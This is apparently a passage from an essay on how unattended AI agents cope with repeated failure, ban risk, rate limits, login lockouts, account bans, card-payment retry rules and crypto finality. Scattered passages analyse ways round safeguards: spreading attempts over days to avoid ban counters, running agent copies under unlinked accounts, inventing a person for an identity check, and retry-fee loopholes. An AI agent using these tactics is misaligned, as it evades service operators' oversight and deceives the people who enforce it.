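Further attempts also bring slower gains when problems vary in difficulty. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the chance of every attempt failing shrinks exponentially on any one problem, but its average across a set shrinks much more slowly because some problems have a tiny chance of success per attempt.

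An agent's own memory may add to the problem. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, suggests that a failed attempt left in the agent's context makes the next attempt worse. If the first attempt succeeds with probability $p_0$ and every later one with a lower probability $p_1$, the chance of success within $K$ attempts is

$$p_0+(1-p_0)\left[1-(1-p_1)^{K-1}\right]$$

Yang applies this to a coding agent that solved 76.1% of a set of real software problems in one attempt and 81.2% in three. Three independent attempts would have solved 98.6%. The formula matches the data if $p_1$ is 11.3%, but Yang chose that value to make it match, so the fit doesn't show that memory caused the shortfall. Hard problems could produce the same pattern. Yang also cites an agent that started each attempt afresh and still reached only 49.5% in five attempts, where independent attempts would have reached 86.7%.

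An agent has more trouble escaping a blind spot when a rejection doesn't explain what went wrong. Cuadron and Gupta told two models only that their work had failed, and let them repair it up to eight times. The share of failures repaired rose from 30% after one round to between 54% and 59% after eight, and no round after the fourth added more than 3 percentage points. Telling a model once which tests had failed helped about as much as three rounds of unexplained rejection. Many websites give little explanation when they reject a form or a payment, partly to avoid helping criminals, so honest agents also get little help in correcting their mistakes.

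Shared blind spots matter most when retries carry no penalty. Suppose an agent succeeds on 10% of attempts at half of all sites and never succeeds at the other half, for an average of 5%. With no ban risk, its chance of eventual success is 50%, compared with 100% for an agent that succeeds on 5% of attempts at every site. With a ban risk of 5%, the chances are 34% and 51%, and with a ban risk of 20%, they are 18% and 21%. The gap narrows because heavy penalties tend to stop both agents before they can make many attempts.

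### Rising ban risk and linked copies

Many systems tolerate an early mistake and become stricter as mistakes accumulate, so a constant ban risk is also a simplification. Suppose the ban risk is 5% after the first failure, 10% after the second, 15% after the third, and so on. The weak agent's chance of succeeding at one step drops from 51% to 23%, while the strong agent's drops only from 98.8% to 98.5% because it rarely fails three times. A rising ban risk is therefore better than a constant one for stopping persistent failures without punishing occasional mistakes.

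If the count of failures resets after a day, an agent can avoid a ban by spreading its attempts over more days. For example, if two failures a day never trigger a ban, an agent with 40 days can make 80 attempts without risking one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the agent has a 55% chance of succeeding at least once.

Running copies of an agent under separate accounts can spread the risk of a ban, but only if the site doesn't link the accounts. Suppose ten copies of the weak agent each have their own account and a 20% risk of a ban per failure. If the site bans each account separately, the chance that at least one copy succeeds is about 90%. If one ban closes all ten accounts and the copies act in turn, the chance drops to 21%, the same as for a single copy.

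Speed can recover some of that. If all ten copies act at once and the site responds only after the last attempt, the chance is 43%. The outcome depends on how quickly the site links the accounts and on what evidence connects them, such as a shared card, a shared network address or an identical way of filling in forms.

### Learning when some mistakes are permanent

In the model, $p$ and $q$ are known. A real agent has to learn them, and it learns the risk of a ban by getting banned. Learning theorists study how agents learn from experience in an unknown environment. Most of their guarantees assume that the agent can recover from any mistake, either because someone resets the environment or because no action makes better outcomes unreachable.

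*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tests what happens in simulated control tasks as that assumption fails. The tasks contain hazards that pull the learner in, and in the irreversible versions the pull is stronger than any force the learner can exert. As the tasks became less reversible, every method that ran without resets ended up trapped, including those designed for safety and those that learn to undo their own actions. Learners that got resets kept learning steadily.

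An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any environment that a computer could simulate, its behaviour eventually becomes as good as the best available from wherever it has ended up. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that an agent meeting this demanding standard will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to bring about its own destruction. They call losing that ability incapacitation, since an advanced agent that can't harm itself can't do much else either.

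The proof has two steps. First, suppose the agent tries something $n$ times and then gives up on it for good. In some conceivable world that matches everything the agent has seen so far, the next try would bring maximum reward forever. The agent does badly in that world and so fails the standard. To meet the standard, it must therefore keep trying everything forever. Second, suppose one of those things destroys the agent with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ each time. The chance of surviving $m$ tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which shrinks to zero as $m$ grows. This resembles the ban model, except that no success ever lets the agent stop.

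The theorem assumes that the real environment doesn't offer near-maximum rewards forever, an assumption called "No Heaven". It describes only what happens in the limit, so destruction could take a week or a billion years. It also covers only agents that explore enough to meet the standard, which excludes an agent that permanently gives up on a login page.

Giving up can be rational. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that can take a guaranteed half-point at every step or pull a lever that might start giving a full point at some unknown time, or might never give one. Pulling the lever at the very start is worth the risk. But if the agent pulls it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a point has dropped to about 1%, and the agent does best to leave it alone. So the theorem is more a reason to doubt the standard than a prediction about agents in general.

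They propose an agent, Mentee, that lets a mentor explore for it. Mentee hands over control when it expects to learn a lot from watching. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often. They tested it on a 10-by-10 grid where about a fifth of the squares were traps that subtracted 30 points at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee outscored the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents while handing over control on about 7% of steps. But Mentee has no overall guarantee of safety, because it may still walk into a trap when it misjudges which action is best.

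In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study how much help an agent needs to avoid catastrophe. They treat each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of surviving every round. Because the chances multiply, small risks compound. An illustrative risk of 1 in 1,000 per round leaves a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds and a less than 1% chance of surviving 5,000.

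"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that in the worst case, an agent that asks a mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to end in catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid it every time. The worst case is a world with many separate regions, where knowing the safe action in one region tells the agent nothing about the others. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the agent makes so many that the risks add up.

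The agent can do better if similar situations call for similar actions and the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. It can then follow its best guess in familiar situations and ask the mentor in unfamiliar ones. Over time, its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of rounds in which it asks falls to zero.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must earn rewards as well as stay out of trouble, with no resets. In its example of why such an agent needs help, the agent must choose between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and without outside information the agent can only guess which is which.

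Their guarantee takes effect very slowly. If describing a situation takes ten numbers, their formula implies that the agent would have to run about four million times as long to halve the share of steps on which it asks for help. The method also requires a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, and they say it isn't ready for practical use.

An unattended agent has no mentor, and the closest model of its position is in *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025). In that model, the agent can either act, for a reward that is at most 1 and may be disastrously negative, or abstain, for a reward of zero. The paper proves that an agent that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough. It also proves that if every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to learn and can only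 abstain. Between those extremes, an agent that acts only in fairly familiar situations, and abstains where the evidence already points to harm, does nearly as well per round in the long run as one that knew the right choices from the start.

These results are about irreparable losses, so they apply much more to a terminal failure than to a ban that the agent can get around with a new account. Liaw and Plaut's result also depends on the agent losing nothing when it abstains, but an agent that pays for its own servers keeps spending money while it abstains. If it has enough money for 40 days and turns down every unfamiliar job, it will avoid most bans, but without income it will still shut down on day 40.

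## Logins, rate limits and revoked keys

Online services mostly respond to a failing or misbehaving agent by limiting its request rate, locking its login, or closing its account. Waiting is enough to get past a rate limit. Unlocking a login usually requires some proof of identity, and an account closure may be permanent.

### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how many requests one identity may make in a given time. Services use rate limits to share capacity and to slow down anyone who floods them, even by accident. A common method is the token-bucket algorithm. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company uses this algorithm for its API, through which other software uses its models.

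Picture a bucket that holds at most $B$ tokens. A token here is a permit to make one request, not one of the fragments of text that models process. Each request uses up one token, and new tokens arrive at a steady rate of $r$ per second until the bucket is full. If the bucket is empty, the service refuses the request. The most requests that it can accept in $t$ seconds is therefore

$$B + rt$$

Suppose a service limits requests with a token bucket that holds 10 tokens and gains one per second, and each request uses one token. If an agent that has been idle sends 30 requests at once, the service accepts 10 and refuses 20. It would have accepted all 30 if the agent had sent them one second apart. Over an hour, the service can accept at most 3,610 requests, only 10 of which come from the tokens already in the bucket, so the bucket's size matters a lot for bursts but hardly at all for long jobs.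 Anthropic warns developers that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests per minute as one per second. An agent that sends five requests together could then get four refusals while staying far below 60 a minute.

An agent that exceeds a rate limit on the Claude API receives an HTTP 429 error, the standard web code for "too many requests". According to Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API*, the error includes the limit the user exceeded and how long to wait. Anthropic counts requests, input text and output text separately, so an agent can reach a limit with a few very long requests.

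An agent that obeys these messages loses little time or money. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* advises developers to wait for at least the stated time or, if the error doesn't state one, to use exponential backoff. This means waiting longer after each refusal, typically twice as long, and adding a small random delay so that programs refused at the same moment don't all retry at once. If the first wait is one second and each later one is twice as long as the one before, $n$ refusals add up to $2^n-1$ seconds of waiting. Ten refusals take about 17 minutes, which costs 18 cents for an agent that spends $15 a day.

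Retrying too fast can turn a short delay into a long one, because OpenAI counts failed requests towards its per-minute limits. Suppose a service allows 60 requests in any 60 seconds, including refused ones, and an agent sends it two per second. The service accepts the first 60 and then refuses every request until the agent slows down, because the past minute always contains too many. Developers can cause this by accident, since OpenAI's own software libraries already retry some errors. If a library makes three attempts each time it is called, and the harness calls it five times, one failing request becomes 15.

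The effect of a limit also depends on whose requests the service counts together. Anthropic sets its limits per organisation, so ten agents on one company's account share a single allowance, and giving each its own key doesn't enlarge it. OpenAI can also apply limits to a single project. Websites that don't require a login often count by network address instead. People in the same office may share an address, so one agent that sends too many requests can use up the allowance for everyone there.

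Quota and billing errors, which need action from the user, can look like temporary rate limits, but OpenAI warns that retrying won't fix them. An unattended agent has no user to add money to the account, so if it mistakes an empty balance for a rate limit, it will waste its remaining time waiting.

Benchmarks often hide this from the model. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, 2025) gave agents 537 questions about companies' finances, along with tools for searching the web and official filings. Its harness showed the model errors such as badly formed requests, but treated rate-limit errors as harmless and resent those requests automatically with exponential backoff. That is reasonable in a test of financial research, because a search engine being busy doesn't reflect the model's skill. However, the scores don't measure whether a model can recognise a rate limit and slow down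 by itself.

GPT-4o Mini, one of the weaker models, would have needed that skill. It made about 25 tool calls per question, often in batches, and kept calling the same tool even when the errors persisted. In the benchmark, this cost less than four cents a question. A service with a small token bucket would have refused many of those batches. The model dates from 2024, and newer ones may behave better.

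### Failed logins

A wrong password will still fail after a wait, so services also cap the total number of failures. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which US federal agencies follow, limit each login method, such as a password or a code-generating app, to 100 failures in a row. A service must disable a method that reaches the limit, but the owner may still be able to log in with another method. If excessive failures involve two methods, the service must disable both. A successful login should clear the count, but requesting a new code by text message must not.

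NIST set the limit at 100 failed attempts to balance the chance of a lucky guess against the trouble of recovering an account. Agencies may choose a lower limit. A limit of 10 would cut an attacker's chance of guessing a six-digit code from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, but more owners would lock themselves out. People's passwords are easier to guess than random codes, so NIST also has services reject common passwords. It wants the list of rejected passwords to be long enough that an attacker is unlikely to guess a permitted one before reaching the limit.

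These rules allow very different numbers of guesses per day. OWASP's *2.2.1 Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, part of version 4 of its security standard for web applications, permits at most 100 failures an hour on one account. NIST suggests waits that grow as failures accumulate, for example from 30 seconds up to an hour. The table assumes that those waits double each time and every guess has a one-in-a-million chance of matching a six-digit code.

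| Limit on one account | Guesses in the first day | Chance of a correct guess that day |
|---|---|---|
| None, at ten guesses a second | 864,000 | 58% |
| 100 failures an hour | 2,400 | 0.24% |
| 100 failures in a row, then disabled | 100 | 0.01% |
| Waits doubling from 30 seconds to an hour | 30 | 0.003% |

An hourly limit alone is weak protection against a patient guesser. At 2,400 guesses a day, the chance of guessing correctly at least once reaches 58% within a year, so a short code also needs a cap on total guesses. With the doubling waits, a guesser would reach the hundredth failure late on the fourth day.

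Anyone who knows a username can fail to log in on purpose and lock the real owner out. CSF Tools' *03.01.08* reproduces another NIST standard, for organisations that hold sensitive government information. It explains that most automatic lockouts are temporary because of this risk. An organisation may lock the account for a set time, delay the next attempt, or keep the account locked until an administrator releases it. A timed lock uses up some of the time an unattended agent has left to work. If only an administrator can lift the lock, the agent has to persuade a person to do it.

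NIST lists three ways to protect owners from such attacks. A service can lengthen the waits, require a bot-detection test before each login, or check whether the visitor's network address, location, timing and browser look normal for that account. The last two cause problems for agents. An agent may fail the bot test even with the right password, and if its owner usually logs in from a phone at home, an agent on a distant server will look like an attacker.

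An agent with the right password should rarely come near the limit. If it mistyped one login in ten at random, it would almost never fail even five times in a row. But software tends to repeat the same mistake exactly. If someone changes the password and the agent still has the old one, every attempt will fail, and a loop that tries once a second will disable the login in under two minutes. NIST's rules help software a little by requiring services to accept password managers and allowing services to ignore stray spaces before or after a password.

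### Keys and accounts at AI companies

Most agents reach their model with an API key, a long random string that software sends with each request in place of a password. Nobody can realistically guess one, so companies worry more about leaks. Anyone who obtains a key can run up charges on the owner's account. GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, scans public code for keys and alerts the companies that issued them, some of which cancel the keys automatically. An agent that publishes its own code with the key still inside can lose its access this way. If it doesn't also have the account login, it needs someone who does to create a new key.

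Losing the whole account is more serious. OpenAI says it may deactivate an account for breaking its usage policies (such as by running scams or sending spam), getting around access restrictions, sharing keys inappropriately or ignoring warnings. It may also temporarily suspend an account if someone seems to have broken into it. Anthropic gives similar reasons and also bans accounts created from countries it doesn't support.

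Neither company lists failing at a task as a reason for a ban, so ordinary failures, such as repeatedly writing bad code, probably carry almost no risk of one, unlike failed logins. The risk comes from how an agent responds to failure. If an agent gets no reply to an email and sends 500 near-copies to other people, the company may reasonably treat it as a spammer, even though its goal is harmless.

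OpenAI also requires some users to verify their identity or age and may deactivate the accounts of those who don't. An unattended agent can therefore lose access even if it has done nothing wrong.

AI companies ban accounts on a large scale. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025. Its figure for the second half, published in January 2026, was about twice as high, and its latest figure is almost eight times higher than that.

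| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

An agent can't work out its own ban risk from these totals, because Anthropic doesn't publish alongside them how many accounts it has or how many of the banned accounts belonged to agents. The totals also give only a rough idea of how many bans were mistakes. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, there would be about 1.2 million mistakes. That is probably much too high, since people who open accounts in bulk for abuse have little reason to appeal. But some people with a good case will not have appealed either.

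OpenAI's main page for such figures, *Trust & transparency*, covers government requests for data and reports of child abuse material, but gives no comparable total of banned accounts. The company also reports its moderation decisions under EU law. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that those data cover only users in the EU and can count a warning as a suspension, so comparing them with Anthropic's totals would be misleading.

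### Renting a model and running one

An unattended agent that rents its only model can't recover on its own from a permanent ban by the AI company. Its harness may still be running and it may still have money, but every request for a next step returns an error, so it can't look for other work or even write an appeal. Its files survive, but someone would have to connect them to another account and restart the agent. If its harness can already call a second company's model, the agent can carry on.

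The same ban doesn't affect an agent that runs a downloaded model on a computer it controls. If it rents that computer, it still depends on a hosting company, which can shut down the whole computer, including the model. The agent also has to pay for hardware that can run a large model, even when it has no work to do.

The cost of running its own model can outweigh the protection this gives an agent against bans. Suppose an agent has $600 and no income. If it rents a model, its total spending is $15 a day and its money lasts 40 days. A server powerful enough to run a similar model costs $60 a day, so the money would last only 10 days. Even if the rented account had a 2% risk of being banned each day, the agent would last about 27 days on average by renting. Running its own model makes more sense if the agent earns enough to cover the server, or if it is doing something that would soon get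 it banned.

An agent that rents its model can also lose access through no fault of its own. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026) reported in June that the US government had barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after Anthropic released them. Anthropic responded by suspending both models for everyone. An agent built on either model would have had to switch to a different one that day.

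### Wrongful bans

Companies also close accounts by mistake, and human customers can struggle to recover them. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes a couple who taught English through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta flagged the accounts for deletion over alleged fraud. The couple appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told them, "You cannot request another review of this decision." More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

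Meta had announced that same month that AI would take over more of the work of judging accounts and handling appeals. Its spokesman told *The New York Times* that the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He also said that Meta's older tools were responsible for all five bans the newspaper had asked about. Meta gave no underlying error rate. Even if the 13% figure is accurate, users could face more mistakes in total. If it is a reduction per decision, making 20% more decisions would be enough to raise the total.

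Appealing quickly can make a mistaken ban worse. In June 2026 OpenAI acknowledged on its status page that a fault had incorrectly suspended some accounts, and it restored them. The incident lasted less than three hours, according to Pulsetic's outside outage log, *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). Madbaron (2026), in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, complains that an immediate appeal was automatically rejected, while users who waited got their accounts back. OpenAI's support staff disputed this, replying that the company had banned Madbaron a day before the mass suspension and that a specialised team had reviewed the case by hand. They also confirmed that they couldn't reopen a final decision.

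If Madbaron's version is right, appealing immediately was the worst response, and an agent with an automatic retry loop would do that. An appeal is also an attempt that can fail permanently, so an agent should check for a wider outage before using its only one.

Another wave of complaints followed in November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) covers reports, which it describes as unverified, that users lost free API accounts, shared team accounts and $200-a-month Pro subscriptions on 7 November, mostly without an email beforehand. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026), describes a subscriber whom OpenAI accused of having a link to another banned account. The subscriber denied ever using a second account, appealed, and received a rejection about an hour later.

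OpenAI's support account directed users to the appeal form without explaining the closures, according to 第一财经's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026). Many complaints came from people who had shared accounts, resold access or signed up in bulk, so some of the closures may have been correct. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many accounts it closed or how many of those closures were mistakes.

A successful appeal may come too late for an agent with little money. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) mentions a security researcher whom OpenAI banned for "Cyber Abuse" and reinstated with an apology 11 days later. A person can wait that long with some inconvenience, but an agent that has $150 left and spends $15 a day on servers would shut down on day 10.

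### Appealing without a person

An agent may be able to submit an appeal. Anthropic lets banned users log in to reach its appeal form, and an agent that can use a browser could fill it in if it still has a working model. OpenAI asks for the account's identification numbers and any relevant context. For disputed charges, it also asks for card details, including the issuing bank and billing postcode. An agent could store all of this in advance if a person had set up the account and supplied the card.

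An agent would have more trouble if the company asked who it was, and this is the case that best supports the barrier view. In its appeal, the agent would have to either admit that no person is behind the account, which could give the company a new reason to keep it closed, or invent a person, which an identity check might expose.

People who can prove their identity don't always succeed either. Constantin describes the case of Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years. Hackers took over Rodney's accounts, and Meta then deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn. Nothing worked until *The New York Times* intervened. An agent could send the messages, but it has no identity documents, and a newspaper is less likely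 to take up its case.

Some users can also take a dispute outside the company. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes an independent body, certified under the EU's Digital Services Act, that hears challenges to social media companies' decisions. It accepts disputes over accounts suspended in the past six months on Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. Only people and organisations in the EU can use the service, so an agent would need one of them to bring the case. The service doesn't cover accounts with AI companies, which a rented model depends on.

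## Declined cards and transfers that cannot be reversed

Card networks charge for repeated payment attempts and forbid some of them. They can also reverse a payment weeks after it goes through. Blockchains allow almost any number of attempts, but nobody can reverse a transfer once it succeeds. An agent's careless retries are therefore mostly a problem with cards, while a single unchecked payment can do far more damage with crypto.

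### From the checkout to the decline

A card payment involves two banks. The issuer gives the buyer the card, and the acquirer collects money for the merchant, often through a processor such as Stripe or PayPal. A network such as Visa or Mastercard carries messages between the banks and sets the rules.

When the agent buying printer paper submits its owner's card details, the merchant or processor usually works out a fraud score, an estimate of how likely the order is to be fraudulent. If the score is acceptable, the acquirer sends the issuer an authorisation request. The issuer checks that the account is open and has enough money, applies its own fraud score, and replies with an approval or a two-character code giving the reason for declining.

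Some of the details used in these scores can count against agents. In April 2026 Visa began offering cheaper processing on some US credit card payments that include a device ID, network address, email address and billing address, according to PayPal's *April 2026 RELEASE GUIDE*. As with logins, an agent on a rented server can look like a thief, because its network address may be in Virginia while its card is registered in Leeds.

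A merchant can have good reason to refuse an order that is probably honest. Suppose a shop buys a box of paper for $32 and sells it for $40. It makes $8 if the order is honest and loses $32 if it is fraudulent, so it breaks even at a fraud risk of 20%. If the network also charges an $8 fee for each fraud, the break-even risk falls to about 17%. With that fee, the shop could sensibly turn away a group of customers even if four in five of them were honest.

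An approval only reserves the money. The merchant collects it later, in a step called clearing. Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025) allow seven days for this after a final authorisation, and 30 days after a preauthorisation, which merchants such as hotels use when they don't yet know the full amount. The merchant can cancel the payment before clearing by sending a reversal, or refund it afterwards. The buyer can also dispute the payment through the issuer, which may then take the money back from the merchant in a chargeback.

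These holds can hurt an agent that has little money. If it has $600 on its card and spends $15 a day, a $300 hold by a hotel cuts the time it can keep running from 40 days to 20. If the agent cancels the room but the hotel never sends the reversal, the issuer may keep the hold for 30 days, and the agent would shut down ten days before the hold ended.

### How many times a merchant may try again

The code that comes with a declined payment determines whether the merchant may try again. Visa sorts these codes into four categories, which PayPal's *How to avoid excessive retries penalties* lists in full. Category 1 means that the issuer will never approve the payment, for example because the account is closed or the card was reported stolen. Category 2 covers problems that may be temporary, such as insufficient funds, a system outage or suspected fraud. Category 3 means that some of the payment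 details are wrong, and Category 4 covers everything else.

| | Visa | Mastercard |
|---|---|---|
| Declines that rule out a retry | All of Category 1 | Lost, stolen or expired card; invalid card number; invalid issuer; instruction to keep the card |
| Retries allowed after other declines | 20 in 30 days | 10 in 24 hours and 35 in 30 days |
| US fee for each retry over the limit | $0.10, or $0.25 across borders | $0.50 |

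Visa now allows more retries but charges more for some of those over the limit. It raised the limit from 15 to 20 in May 2025, according to PayPal's *April 2025 RELEASE GUIDE*, and the cross-border fee from $0.15 to $0.25 in April 2026. After a Category 1 decline, it charges the fee from the first retry. PayPal applies the limit of 20 to Category 3, but *Changes to Visa system integrity fees* (2026), a notice from the processor Checkout.com, describes a fee that starts once a merchant has more than 25,000 Category 3 declines in 30 days.

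Visa and Mastercard treat a wrong expiry date differently. If the issuer declines the printer-paper order with the code for an expired card, Visa puts the decline in Category 3 and lets the merchant try again. Mastercard forbids another attempt at the same purchase with the same card number and expiry date. Both networks allow an agent to correct the date and try again, but if it presses "pay" without correcting the date, it causes the merchant to break Mastercard's rules.

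Mastercard also sends advice codes about whether and when to retry. If a card has too little money, Mastercard may recommend waiting an hour, a day, or as long as ten days. Another code means "do not try again". This is much better guidance than most websites give after a failure, but it goes to the merchant. The buyer often sees only a message that the payment didn't go through, so a shopping agent has to guess the reason.

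The merchant's side pays the retry fees, so a shopping agent can run up charges that it never sees. Processors protect merchants by blocking further attempts once a card reaches the fee limits. TabaPay's *Excessive Retry Rules* describe a system that blocks a card at a merchant after a single Visa Category 1 decline. It also blocks a Visa card after more than 20 consecutive declines for the same amount within 30 days, and a Mastercard after more than 10 declines in a day.

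An agent that sells things would pay the fees itself. Suppose it bills a customer $40 for a subscription, the card has too little money, and the agent's software retries every hour for 30 days. In the US, the fees for those 719 retries would be about $70 on a Visa card and more than $340 on a Mastercard, though a processor might well intervene before then.

To count retries, a card network has to decide which attempts are for the same payment, and merchants have exploited gaps in how networks do this. Visa compares details such as the merchant, the card and the amount. Many merchants store a token, which is a number that stands in for the card number. PayPal notes that if a token fails and the merchant then tries the real card number, Visa charges no retry fee.

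Mastercard used to charge its fee for ignoring "do not try again" only if the second attempt was for the same amount, so some systems avoided the fee by changing the amount. Mastercard dropped the same-amount condition in the US and Canada on 1 January 2026, according to TabaPay's *Important Updates to Mastercard Merchant Advice Code (MAC) Program Standards*. A month later TD (2026), a Canadian bank that serves merchants, raised its charge for such retries from $0.05 to $0.78. An agent that experiments could easily discover a trick like this, but couldn't rely on it continuing to work.

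### When customers dispute an agent's sales

Disputes are a bigger danger than retry fees for an agent that earns its living by selling. Visa measures them with a ratio that covers online and other remote card payments:

$$\text{VAMP ratio}=\frac{\text{fraud reports}+\text{disputes}}{\text{settled payments}}$$

Under the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP), a payment that the issuer reports as fraud and the customer also disputes can count twice in the numerator of the VAMP ratio. According to Visa's fact sheet (2025), the ratio at which Visa considers a merchant excessive fell from 2.2% to 1.5% on 1 April 2026 in the US, Canada, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. The merchant must also have at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in a month. According to PayPal, the fine is $8 for each report or dispute, so a merchant with the minimum 1,500 owes $12,000 for that month.

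A small seller won't have 1,500 disputes, but it can still face fees because of its acquirer's other customers. If the acquirer's overall ratio reaches 0.5%, merchants with a ratio of 0.5% or more pay $4 per case. If the overall ratio reaches 0.7%, those merchants pay $8. Mastercard's main programme begins at 100 chargebacks in a month and a rate of 1.5%, with a higher tier at 300 chargebacks and 3%, according to TabaPay's *Network Monitoring Programs*.

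Visa also counts enumeration, its term for guessing card details in bulk. Acquirers have to act before such attempts at a merchant reach both 300,000 in a month and 20% of its authorisation requests. An agent trying three expiry dates makes no difference to whether a merchant reaches those thresholds.

Declines can lead to an investigation too. Mastercard's new rules on "scam merchants" took full effect on 24 July 2026, according to Cartis Payments' *The burden is shifting. Do we applaud or condemn Mastercard?*. They require acquirers to look into warning signs, such as a marked drop in the share of payments that issuers approve, within 72 hours. If that is right, an agent that keeps retrying bad cards could be investigated even if no customer complains.

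### The lists of terminated merchants

A merchant that loses its account with one acquirer can lose access to most others. When an acquirer closes an account for fraud, serious rule-breaking or too many chargebacks, it has to report the merchant to shared databases, Mastercard's MATCH and Visa's VMSS. Stripe's *Terminated merchant files* explains that a listing lasts five years and that most processors automatically reject listed merchants.

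Some of the reasons for a listing are numerical, and a merchant can meet them without breaking a rule on purpose:

| List | Problem | Rate in one month | Minimum in the same month |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCH | Chargebacks | More than 1% of sales | $5,000 |
| MATCH | Fraud | 8% of sales value | 10 fraudulent payments totalling $5,000 |
| VMSS | Disputes | 1.8% | 1,000 disputes |
| VMSS | Fraud | 1.8% of sales value | $250,000 |

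The $5,000 minimum protects very small sellers. An agent that earns $60 a day takes in about $1,800 a month, so it would rarely have $5,000 of chargebacks. Larger orders are riskier because MATCH sets no minimum number of chargebacks. A shop with 90 sales in a month would qualify for listing after a single disputed order of $5,000 if its acquirer then closed the account. It would still qualify if it later won the dispute.

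With few sales, luck matters a great deal. An agent that completes 20 projects a month at $5,000 each would qualify in any month with a single chargeback. If each project has a 0.5% chance of ending in one, which is only half the permitted rate, the chance that this happens at least once in a year is

$$1-0.995^{240}\approx 70\%$$

The acquirer would still have to decide to close the account, and it might keep a seller with an otherwise good record. But the seller can do little to lower its risk except take smaller orders or find more customers.

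The lists make it hard to come back under a new business name. An entry includes the address, phone number and tax number of both the business and its owner, plus the business's website and the owner's name. Acquirers must search MATCH before they sign up a merchant. The search also finds names that sound similar, according to Mastercard's *MATCH Pro*. If the search finds nothing and another acquirer later reports the merchant, Mastercard emails the acquirer that searched. Since October 2026 the search has also led to a risk score for the merchant, so a clean record may no longer be enough to get signed up.

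Only the acquirer that put a merchant on the list can remove it, and in general only if the entry was a mistake. A merchant on MATCH for failing to meet the card industry's security standard can also get off by meeting that standard. Visa doesn't let merchants appeal directly.

An unattended agent has no tax number, so a person or company would have to act as the owner of its business and bear the consequences. Insolvency is a reason for being placed on either list. If the agent ran out of money while it still owed work to its customers, that owner could lose card processing for five years without having defrauded anyone.

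*Click Trajectories* (2011), a study of spam by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, supports the idea that merchant accounts are a choke point. The researchers followed spam advertisements to the shops behind them and bought goods to see which banks collected the money. A few banks processed payments for 95% of the spam-advertised drugs, counterfeit luxury goods and software in their data. Spammers could replace a web address quickly and cheaply, but a new merchant account took more time and money, and few banks would open one.

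A year later, in *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues described how brand owners put pressure on those banks. The brand owners made test purchases to identify the sellers' merchant accounts, then complained to the card networks, which led the banks to close the accounts. Some sellers of counterfeit software went out of business. Others found new banks and began screening their customers to keep out test buyers.

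These results complicate the price view, which is based on spammers. Spammers could keep operating after bans on their email accounts and web addresses, but bans on their merchant accounts sometimes put them out of business. The studies predate the wide use of stablecoins, though, and a seller whose customers will pay in crypto now has another option.

### Why a confirmed transfer is final

To make a crypto payment, a wallet's holder uses the wallet's secret key to sign a message that names the recipient and the amount. The computers that run the blockchain check that the signature is valid and that the wallet holds enough money, then add the transfer to a shared record. They don't calculate a fraud score or check whether the amount is unusual.

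Blockchains don't punish failure the way card networks do. They ignore any message with a wrong signature. Some transfers fail at a later stage and still cost a fee, but no number of failures gets a wallet closed. After an agent sends a thousand malformed transfers, a correct one will still go through.

The finality comes from the way the record grows. Transfers go into blocks, and each block contains a fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old transfer means replacing every block since. On Bitcoin, adding a block takes a great deal of computing. The 2008 paper that introduced Bitcoin, under the name Satoshi Nakamoto, treats an attack as a race. If an attacker controls a share $a$ of the network's computing power, with $a$ below one half, and is $z$ blocks behind, the chance of ever catching up is

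$$\left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^z$$

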